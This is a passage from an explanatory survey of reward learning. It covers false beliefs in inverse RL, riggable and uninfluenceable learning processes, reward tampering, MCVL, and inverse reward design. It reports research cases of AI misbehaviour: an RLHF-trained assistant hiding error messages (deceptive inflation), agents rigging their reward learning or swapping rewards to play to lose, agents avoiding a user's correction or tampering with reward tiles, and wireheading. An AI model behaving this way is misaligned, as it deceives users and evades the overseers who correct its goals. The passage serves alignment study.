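Joint estimation can recover false beliefs if the learner knows the structure of the task and only a few numbers are missing. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes, whose colours give unreliable hints about whether they contain food. Food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per step, but the animal believed the probability was 0.2. It was also wrong about how quickly food disappeared and how to read the colours. Its reward was 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing a button to open a box, and −0.2 for each move. Wu and colleagues recovered both the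 animal's internal model and its rewards from its observations and actions.

This is consistent with the substitution formula of Wei and colleagues, which may need a separate reward adjustment for every state and action to compensate for a different internal model. The simulated animal had only a few costs, which applied everywhere, and this left much less freedom to make such adjustments. But the learner had to know in advance which few numbers the animal might have wrong.

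### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner without such knowledge can't make up for it by preferring the simplest explanation. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on the reward function, such as false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

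Without further assumptions, the policy $\pi$ doesn't restrict the reward at all, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. A 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the learner then follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

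Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applied to our driver, three of the simplest explanations would be:

- She has no preferences and follows a fixed rule that tells her which way to turn.
- She likes exactly the turns that she makes, for their own sake, and always does what she likes best at that moment.
- She dislikes exactly those turns, and always does what she likes least.

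A short program can construct any of these pairs from the driver's policy. Conversely, a program that outputs any valid pair needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward, to output the policy. No valid pair can therefore be much simpler than these three. A similar argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. If a sensible pair $(p,R)$ explains the policy, the policy also fits a person who has the reward $-R$ and always plans as if it were $R$, and reversing both signs adds very little to the program.

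Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the three above, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone doesn't determine these details. The argument for the conjecture is informal, but even if the conjecture is false, the learner still has a problem, because the short explanations would be about as simple as the sensible one.

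The results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but only by already knowing that explanation. The proofs require only that the language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers.

Researchers have responded by adding assumptions. Reddy and colleagues cite the result to explain why joint estimation did poorly in their simulation, and in their own method they assume that people plan well with a false model of the world. This rules out a driver who deliberately does what she likes least, but not one who wants to avoid going home and takes the low road because she thinks it leads out of town.

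Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they specify what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and how others are being irrational.

In an experiment from *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched animations of a player collecting keys from closed boxes to reach one of four gems. They judged which gem the player wanted and rated statements about what the player believed was in the boxes. For example, if a player who needed a blue key walked past a box, participants concluded that the player didn't believe it held one.

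A model in which the player plans roughly efficiently matched these judgements closely, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler model, in which the player always moves physically closer to the goal, had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.04 under the same prior. People therefore seem to assume that others plan ahead efficiently. But the player always knew where the keys were, so the experiment doesn't show how well people recognize a false belief.

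### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists have studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They want to predict how people would respond to a new tax or regulation, and to do this they must separate preferences from beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain why behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them by counting unknowns. With 10 states and 2 actions, a policy has 10 independent numbers, while the reward has 20 and the person's beliefs about transitions have another 180.

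The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the transition probabilities are correct. The economist can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. This removes 180 of the 200 unknowns, but Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption. Assuming rational expectations has the same effect as an infinite $\lambda$ in the method of Wei and colleagues.

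Rawat and Rust point out that model-free IRL methods implicitly make this assumption of rational expectations, even though they never estimate the transition probabilities and instead work directly from records of what happened after each action. If every recorded trip on the low road ended in water, a model-free method would infer that the driver didn't mind the water.

Such an error may show up only when conditions change. Suppose the council puts up a sign saying that the road is flooded. Under rational expectations, the driver already knows this, so the economist predicts that she will still take the low road 88% of the time. But if she had thought the road was dry, and the water would reduce her reward by 10, she will now take it only 0.03% of the time.

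Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational. It is often unclear whether people make poor choices because their beliefs are wrong or because they can't work out the best choice. A player who crashes in Lunar Lander might have either problem.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

People can also be wrong about what has already happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task, and an algorithm infers a reward from the comparisons. The standard algorithm assumes that the person sees everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the person doesn't.

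In their model, the evaluator sees observations $o$ and forms a belief $B(h\mid o)$ about the full history $h$ of what happened. The evaluator then compares the expected returns of the two attempts under this belief, with softmax noise. If each history always produces the same observations $o(h)$, standard RLHF with unlimited data learns the return

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h)=\sum_{h'}B(h'\mid o(h))\,G(h')$$

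up to a constant, where $G$ is the true return. Training on it therefore favours attempts that look good to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues use the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees no message thinks there is a 60% chance that the installation worked and a 40% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error. If a success has a reward of 5 and a hidden failure has a reward of −2, the evaluator values silence at $0.6\times5-0.4\times2=2.2$. The assistant can also print a long log that proves success but lowers the reward by 1 because it wastes the user's time.

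| What the assistant did | True return | Return that RLHF learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded, no log | 5 | 2.2 |
| Succeeded, long log | 4 | 4 |
| Failed, showed the error | −1 | −1 |
| Failed, hid the error | −2 | 2.2 |

An assistant trained on the learned return would hide its errors and print a long log after every success, even though users would be better off without the log. Lang and colleagues call the first behavior *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if observations are deterministic, any policy that is optimal for the learned return but suboptimal for the true return must show at least one of these problems.

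The evaluator's belief may be reasonable at the start. Perhaps 60% of silent runs were successes before training. But as the assistant learns to hide errors and to print logs after successes, the share of silent runs that are failures rises. An ideal Bayesian evaluator who knew the true dynamics and the assistant's exact policy would give feedback that led to the right policy, but Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

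If the designers know how the evaluator forms beliefs, they can include this in the algorithm, but the feedback may still be ambiguous. In the example, they can infer that silence is worth 2.2 on average, but this would also be true if a quiet success were worth 3 and a hidden failure 1. Lang and colleagues prove that considering all the comparisons together sometimes removes such ambiguity, but that in other cases the ambiguity is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. In small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the evaluator's limited view could improve performance. Lang and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training with evaluators who had a partial view or limited time led to deceptive behaviour.

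### Finding out what someone believed

The best remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Inferring a person's internal model from tasks with known rewards works well for lasting misconceptions, such as a wrong idea of how a spacecraft responds to its engines. Reddy and colleagues assume that this model stays the same from one task to the next, which is plausible for players who have practised but still find the controls unintuitive.

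The flooded road is different because the driver learns about the flood as soon as she reaches it, so the observer would have to test her beforehand. For example, the observer could offer a bonus, worth 20 to her, for arriving with a dry car. If she then chose the low road, she almost certainly thought it was dry. The test fails if the observer is wrong about her reward, for instance if she doesn't care about the bonus.

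A prior on accuracy requires no extra tasks or questions. It suits demonstrators who understand the dynamics, such as the experts in the MuJoCo tests. When people may be mistaken, it can lead the learner to interpret their mistakes as preferences. For example, the learner may conclude from a flooded trip that the driver likes the low road whether it is wet or dry. A designer who uses such a prior should at least check whether the learner's decisions change with $\lambda$, as the car's choice did between 0.5 and 1.

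The obvious way to find out about a single fact is to ask. Suppose that every driver who thought the road was dry says so, and that 20% of those who knew about the flood say the same to avoid looking reckless. If the car starts with even odds that the driver was mistaken, this answer raises the probability to 83%, and the car should take the hill road.

People are probably less reliable about how things work. The unassisted Lunar Lander players rated their understanding of the physics at 4.58 out of 7 on average, although they also reported crashing often. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to answers, because speech is another kind of behaviour. Treating an answer as sincere is a normative assumption, though one that most people would accept.

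A system might check a person's answer about their beliefs against what they did by using the approach of Ying and colleagues. It uses a language model to translate a statement about someone's beliefs into logic, then calculates how probable the statement is given their actions. In their experiment, however, observers rated the statements, and nobody asked the player about them.

The observer can also wait until the person discovers the truth. Suppose that turning back at the water's edge and taking the hill road would reduce the driver's reward by 4. If driving through the water would reduce it by 10, she turns back 99.8% of the time. If she doesn't mind water, she drives on 98% of the time. Her choice there almost settles whether she minds water, provided that she can see how deep it is.

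## Learning the reward while acting: the child who asks a parent

An agent that learns its reward while acting can affect what evidence it will see, whereas a robot that infers a reward from recorded demonstrations cannot change the recordings. If some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may have a reason to seek evidence for the easy ones.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child choosing a career. One reward function, $R_B$, rewards becoming a banker, and another, $R_D$, rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career, so the child will get a reward of 10 under $R_B$ but only 1 under $R_D$. The child asks one parent which reward function is right and adopts the answer.

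Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents. If the child is sure they will agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward.

### Learning processes

A history lists the agent's actions and observations, and it is complete when the interaction ends. The child acts only once, so there are four complete histories, $MB$ (ask the mother, hear "banker"), $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. Armstrong and colleagues use reward functions that assign a single number to each complete history. They define a learning process $\rho$ as any rule that, given a complete history $h$, assigns probabilities $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ to reward functions. The child's rule gives $R_B$ probability 1 after $MB$ or $FB$, and $R_D$ probability 1 after $MD$ or $FD$.

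The definition covers many processes that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes an agent whose reward function depends on which side of a coin is up. The agent can look at the coin or set it to heads. Either way, it becomes certain of its reward function, and the rule connecting the coin to the reward is the same.

To tell such cases apart, Armstrong and colleagues bring in the environment $\mu$, which gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. It covers other people's replies as well as physics. The child considers four environments, $BB$, $BD$, $DB$ and $DD$, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second the father's. A learning process is *uninfluenceable*, given a prior over environments, if there is some distribution $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that every complete history satisfies

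$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

This is the update rule for reward-free observations, with the whole environment in place of the dynamics $T$. As before, the agent can learn about its reward only if its beliefs about rewards and environments are correlated. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, says more simply that the agent should be unsure of the correct reward only because it is unsure of the initial state of the world.

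A weaker condition concerns only averages. We can average reward functions like numbers, so an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ is worth 5.5 to the child. A learning process is *unriggable* if, after any history, the expected final reward function doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows from then on, and *riggable* otherwise. Looking at a fair coin leaves the expected reward function halfway between the two candidates, but setting the coin to heads moves it all the way to one of them.

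Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's future beliefs about the environment, averaged over what it might observe, equal its present beliefs whatever it does. The expected reward function depends only on those averaged beliefs, so the agent's actions can't change it either.

### One rule under three priors

The child's rule falls into a different class under each of three priors:

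| Child's prior over environments | Expected reward function if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $BB$ and $DD$, 1/2 each | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, 1/4 each | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| $BD$ for certain | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

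Under the first prior, we can let $R_B$ be the correct reward in $BB$ and $R_D$ the correct reward in $DD$. The child can then learn which of the two environments is real by asking either parent.

Under the second prior, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child can't shift the average by choosing whom to ask. But the process is still influenceable, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a suitable $P(R\mid\mu)$ exists. After $MB$, the child is certain of $R_B$, and the environments $BB$ and $BD$ are equally likely. The average of $P(R_B\mid BB)$ and $P(R_B\mid BD)$ must therefore be 1, so both must be 1. After $FD$, the child is certain of $R_D$, and $BD$ and $DD$ are equally likely, so $P(R_D\mid BD)$ must also be 1. The two reward functions would then both have probability 1 in $BD$, which is impossible. When the parents disagree, the environment alone doesn't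 determine which career is right, because that depends on which parent the child asks.

Under the third prior, the child knows both answers in advance and simply prefers 10 to 1.

### Playing to lose

Unriggability does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess after a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If tails, it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward function keeps its probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. If it wins half its games when it tries to win, and can lose 99% when it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

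The agent in the two-room problem could not change the correlation, but the chess agent can. Unriggability fixes the marginal probability of each reward function, but not how the agent's reward correlates with its colour.

The child with four equally likely environments has a similar loophole. If the child were allowed to toss a coin instead of asking, and to adopt the result, the expected reward function would be the same as before. The child would therefore prefer the coin whenever tossing it was quicker than finding a parent.

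### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, along with a prior that makes the same predictions about observations. An agent with the new process has the same optimal policy. The construction may need strange rewards and a larger set of environments.

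For the child with four equally likely environments, the original set is large enough, but the rewards have to be mixtures:

| Environment | Reward function | Value to the child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $BB$ | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ | 14.5 |
| $BD$ or $DB$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 5.5 |
| $DD$ | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ | −3.5 |

After $MB$, the child can't tell $BB$ from $BD$, so it averages 14.5 and 5.5 to get 10. After $FD$, it averages 5.5 and −3.5 to get 1. Both averages match the original process, but no parent would recognize the individual rewards. For example, if both parents say "banker", the correct reward function penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor.

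The same construction works for the chess agent if we add environments in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the agent swaps. In an environment where it would land heads without a swap and tails with one, the reward is 3/2 of the reward for a white win minus 1/2 of the reward for a black win. The resulting process satisfies the definition of uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps the rewards and plays to lose. A designer who relies on this property for protection has to check that $P(R\mid\mu)$ assigns sensible rewards to believable environments.

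### Losing under every reward function

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the father would give a reward of 10 under $R_B$ and 1 under $R_D$, while asking the mother would give 9 and 0, so asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. But the child evaluates each option using the reward function it would learn from that parent's answer. It therefore compares 9 under $R_B$ for asking the mother with 1 under $R_D$ for asking the father, and asks the mother.

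Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. A policy does this if some other policy is guaranteed a better result under every reward function that the process could select. They prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this. For each reward function, some threshold lies below every outcome of the better policy and above every outcome of the worse one. Since the expected reward function is the same under both policies, the expected threshold is too, so the better policy has the higher value.

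Riggable processes don't always lead to such a sacrifice, but each of them would if its reward functions were relabelled suitably. Relabelling keeps the rule from histories to labels and changes only which reward function each label stands for. To see why this is enough, take the last point at which the agent's choice can shift the expected reward function. Suppose action $a$ leads on average to $R_1$ and action $a'$ to $R_2$, and relabel them so that they have these values:

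| | After $a$ | After $a'$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $R_2$ | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions assign $a'$ 1 more than $a$. But the agent ends up with $R_1$ as its reward function if it takes $a$, for a value of 1, and $R_2$ if it takes $a'$, for a value of 0, so it takes $a$.

### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues' repair works for any learning process. They compare three instructions to a new agent. "Maximize the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable, since the agent can't change the past. "Maximize the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" is highly riggable, since the agent can write the reward itself. "Maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on" is also uninfluenceable. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but that message isn't evidence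 of what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

To apply this idea in general, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and define

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

The sum runs over the complete histories that the default policy would have produced in environment $\mu$, not over the agent's real actions. If the child's default is to ask the mother, the correct reward function is the one she would name, whether or not the child asks her. This also resolves the contradiction that environment $BD$ caused, because $R_B$ is now correct there.

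An appendix to the paper describes an algebraic alternative that makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward after each action. This method can also produce mixtures such as $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$.

### The gridworld tests

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Taking the money ends the episode with a reward of 10 under $R_B$, and taking the stethoscope ends it with a reward of 1 under $R_D$. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then the agent gives $R_B$ and $R_D$ equal weight.

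The standard agent uses this process as it stands. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking to the mother, so it treats her answer as correct. Both used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and Armstrong and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times. These are the values of the policies the agents learned, where the "true" value takes the mother's answer as correct:

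| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

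In the first case, the standard agent spends four extra turns on a question whose answer it already knows. Its rule gives $R_B$ full weight only if the mother's answer is in the history, so if it didn't ask, it would value the money at 5 instead of 10. Going straight to the money would get 0.4 more reward under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Either parent's answer would commit it to $R_D$, under which it could get at most 0.7 after visiting the father. If it doesn't ask, it can take the money at half weight for a nominal 4.9. But under $R_D$, the reward both parents would have named, it gets only the penalty for one turn.

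In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent gets 5.2 on average. The other half, it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, so the true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and gets 5.0.

The true values depend on the choice of default policy. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent would have been right in the third case, and its 9.5 in the first would have been −0.5. The designers decided in advance that the mother's answer would count, although she is no more reliable than the father in this world. The original process had left that decision to the agent.

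### The price of settling it in advance

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. If the agent's actions can affect whether and how people modify the process, the agent has some control over its final reward. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out much of it rigorously before they switch the agent on. In the child's case, they would also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply.

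*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes another drawback. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the child starts training as a banker and is miserable, and the mother changes her mind. If the child had followed the default policy and only asked her, she would never have seen the misery, so the child ignores her new advice.

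Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could use uninfluenceable learning but plan as if its current learning process will never change. Such an agent has no reason to prevent people from replacing the process, or to provoke them into doing so. If the process causes trouble, people can replace it with one that returns the reward function they have installed. The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for changes to the process.

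### When the agent can change the person

A fixed reward function can still give an agent a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose reward function is always the amount its teacher smiles. The learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does changes the reward function. But the agent could get more reward by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't match its name, and that this line of research is probably a dead end without further constraints.

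*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. One of the eight objectives it compares, *natural shifts reward*, closely resembles the counterfactual repair. This objective evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing.

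In their example of how this can fail, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. An assistant that follows those preferences would motivate him to become a poet. But once he is one, he hates it, and by his new preferences each further step is worth −10. The assistant has made him into someone who rejects the standard by which it is judged, even though it hasn't tampered with the standard itself.

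Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any change to how the person's preferences would have evolved. Under this rule, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They find that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and suggest there may be no straightforward solution.

### Tampering, and links between reward and dynamics

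Everitt and colleagues analyse the broader problem of *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A visit to the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. They derive what an optimal agent of each design would do:

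| Design | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Maximizes its current reward function and plans for the effect of changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Maximizes its current reward function and ignores future changes | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Infers the intended reward from the user's input | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
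| Uses the reward function that would result from going to the user and staying there | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The last two designs are uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has reason to affect the user's input only to make it more informative about the intended (or counterfactual) reward function. This may still be dangerous, since the agent might interrogate the user by force.

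One assumption is that the dynamics and the reward parameters don't influence each other and have no common cause. The seeded lawn violates this assumption, because recent seeding makes the ground soft and the owner protective. A delivery robot that understands this can ask the owner about the grass to find out whether its wheels will slip, which gives it a second reason to seek the owner's input. The learning process can still be uninfluenceable, because asking doesn't shift the expected reward function. But the correlation removes the guarantee that the robot wants the input only for what it reveals about the reward.

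The two uninfluenceable designs also differ in what the designers have to supply. To infer the intended reward directly, the agent needs a model of how the user's input depends on that reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this model from data. The designers have to supply it, and a wrong model may lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction. The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function and if the user would behave the same way under the default policy.

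### Recent work on protecting a reward

Two 2025 papers prove that tampering is optimal for idealized agents that maximize the reward they receive. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, one action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, while honest work always earns less. Repeating that action forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy can achieve. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves a similar result for an agent that can rewire its reward. Both results follow almost directly from their assumptions, but they show that greater skill doesn't make such an agent safer.

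*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of maximizing the current reward function into a practical algorithm, MCVL. When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from what its learned reward model predicts, the algorithm simulates further training with and without the new experience. It then scores both policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. If the policy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

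Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three MuJoCo tasks. In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds problem, diamonds are worth 1 and rocks −1, but a switch makes the observed reward for a rock +10. Ordinary learners exploited such loopholes, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. They also prove that if the agent's estimates of a policy's true return are never off by more than $\epsilon$, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$.

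MCVL protects a reward that the agent has already learned, so it needs initial data without tampering. In a box-moving task, 300 steps of safe pretraining were enough in all ten runs, but with no pretraining MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. An agent that started out valuing rocks by mistake, as in the 2019 example, would probably reject the user's correction, because gathering diamonds would score badly by its current standard.

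The method can also fail if the agent is wrong about the dynamics. In one gridworld, the agent has to water tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. An MCVL agent avoided the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes. Without that model, the agent's forecasts included the imaginary tomatoes, so its reward model gave it no reason to avoid the bucket.

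## Treating stated and received rewards as evidence

An agent could treat a written reward function, or a reward signal it receives, as evidence of what people want, whereas MCVL protects a reward the agent has already learned. To interpret this evidence, the agent needs a model of how it arose, which usually involves the dynamics.

Rewards can mislead if the designers write down the wrong reward function or if the agent tampers with its reward, which researchers also call wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that better specification helps with the first problem, but the second needs a design in which the agent can't control its own reward signal.

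### Inverse reward design

Designers usually write a reward function with certain environments in mind and check that it would lead to good behaviour there. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about which behaviour is good in the training environment, rather than as a definition of what is good everywhere.

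They describe a trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and its reward by a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the proxy, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment, including its dynamics. The probability that a designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb E\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big),$$

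where $\pi$ is the behaviour of a robot that optimizes the proxy in the training environment. This is the softmax model again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. The parameter $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at the job. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior on $w^*$ to get a posterior over true rewards.

The same written reward can therefore mean different things under different training dynamics. Suppose the delivery robot's designers know whether the owner minds wheels on the grass, and they choose between a written reward of 0 and one of −2 for each step of driving on the lawn. If they have firm ground in mind, their choice matters, because the robot crosses the lawn with a reward of 0 and takes the path with −2. If they have soft ground in mind, crossing is worth at most 6.75 and the path is worth 7.29, so the robot takes the path whichever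 reward they choose.

Suppose that they wrote 0, that $\beta=3$ and that the robot starts with even odds on the owner's wishes:

| Ground the designers had in mind | Probability of writing 0 if the owner is indifferent | Probability of writing 0 if the owner minds | Robot's probability that the owner is indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | 92% | 5% | 95% |
| Soft | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Now the robot reaches a lawn it knows is firm. If the designers had firm ground in mind, crossing is worth about 8.0 on average, and the robot should cross. If they had soft ground in mind, crossing is worth 7.2, and it should take the path. A robot that took the written 0 literally would cross in both cases.

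Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot knows the training environment. If it instead gave even odds to the two kinds of ground the designers might have had in mind, the written 0 would raise its probability of an indifferent owner to 72%. Finding out which ground they had in mind would move that probability up to 95% or back down to 50%, so the robot's belief about the owner would be correlated with its belief about the ground. The inference depends on the environment the designers pictured, even if they were mistaken. Designers who wrongly thought the lawn was soft would have had no reason to choose the reward for grass carefully, just as the driver who thought the road was dry had no reason to avoid it.

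### Terrain that the designer never considered

In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer called Alice expects her robot to encounter dirt and grass. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

No trajectory in the training environment touches lava, so the number of steps on lava is 0 whatever proxy Alice writes. The likelihood therefore does not depend on the true weight on lava. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the other weights, the robot's belief about it does not change, and a proxy that gives lava a weight of 0 is no evidence that lava is harmless.

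This uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot. Suppose weights of −10, 0 and +10 on lava are equally likely, and a route with one step on lava reduces the travel penalty by 2. The lava route is better by 2 on average, so a robot that plans with the posterior mean, as Ramachandran and Amir's agent does, drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior. The lava route is then worse by 8, so the robot goes around.

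The robot can look for the worst weights once for a whole trajectory or separately at each step. Looking separately at each step was much more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because the sample then needs only one bad value for each kind of terrain, whereas looking once per trajectory requires a single set of weights that is bad for every kind at once.

The robot also needs a baseline for its features. Adding a constant to every feature never changes which plan has the highest expected reward, but it can change which plan has the best worst-case reward. If the designer encodes one of two actions as all zeros, that action is worth 0 under every set of weights, and the robot picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. Measuring features relative to their average in the training environment worked best. With this baseline, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour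 when it is unsure.

The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot touched lava in four settings:

- The robot could recognize lava, but the proxy's weight on it was random.
- Two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target.
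- The robot saw only 50 noisy numbers per cell, and the designer fitted the proxy directly to those numbers.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but the designer first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target and wrote the proxy on its output.

In the two-sensor setting, the proxy could put its weight on either sensor without changing any behaviour in training. The robot learned not to rely on the difference between the sensors and went to a target that both recognized. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in this setting and the first, and worked about as well with the raw numbers, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. The classifier setting was much harder for every method. The classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target, and the robot had to work out which simple reward would explain the training behaviour and how uncertain to be about it.

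Exact inference takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. As a shortcut, the robot can solve the training environment once, using the actual proxy, then treat the result as $\beta$ expert demonstrations and run IRL. This method therefore has the same limits as IRL from a single environment, including the ambiguity from potential shaping.

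As with demonstrations, more environments help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment. It assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and the environment it was written for, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods. For example, suppose the designer writes 0 for a soft lawn and −2 for a firm one. These conflict if taken literally, but if the robot treats them as evidence, the 0 doesn't change its beliefs and the −2 makes it 92% sure that the owner minds.

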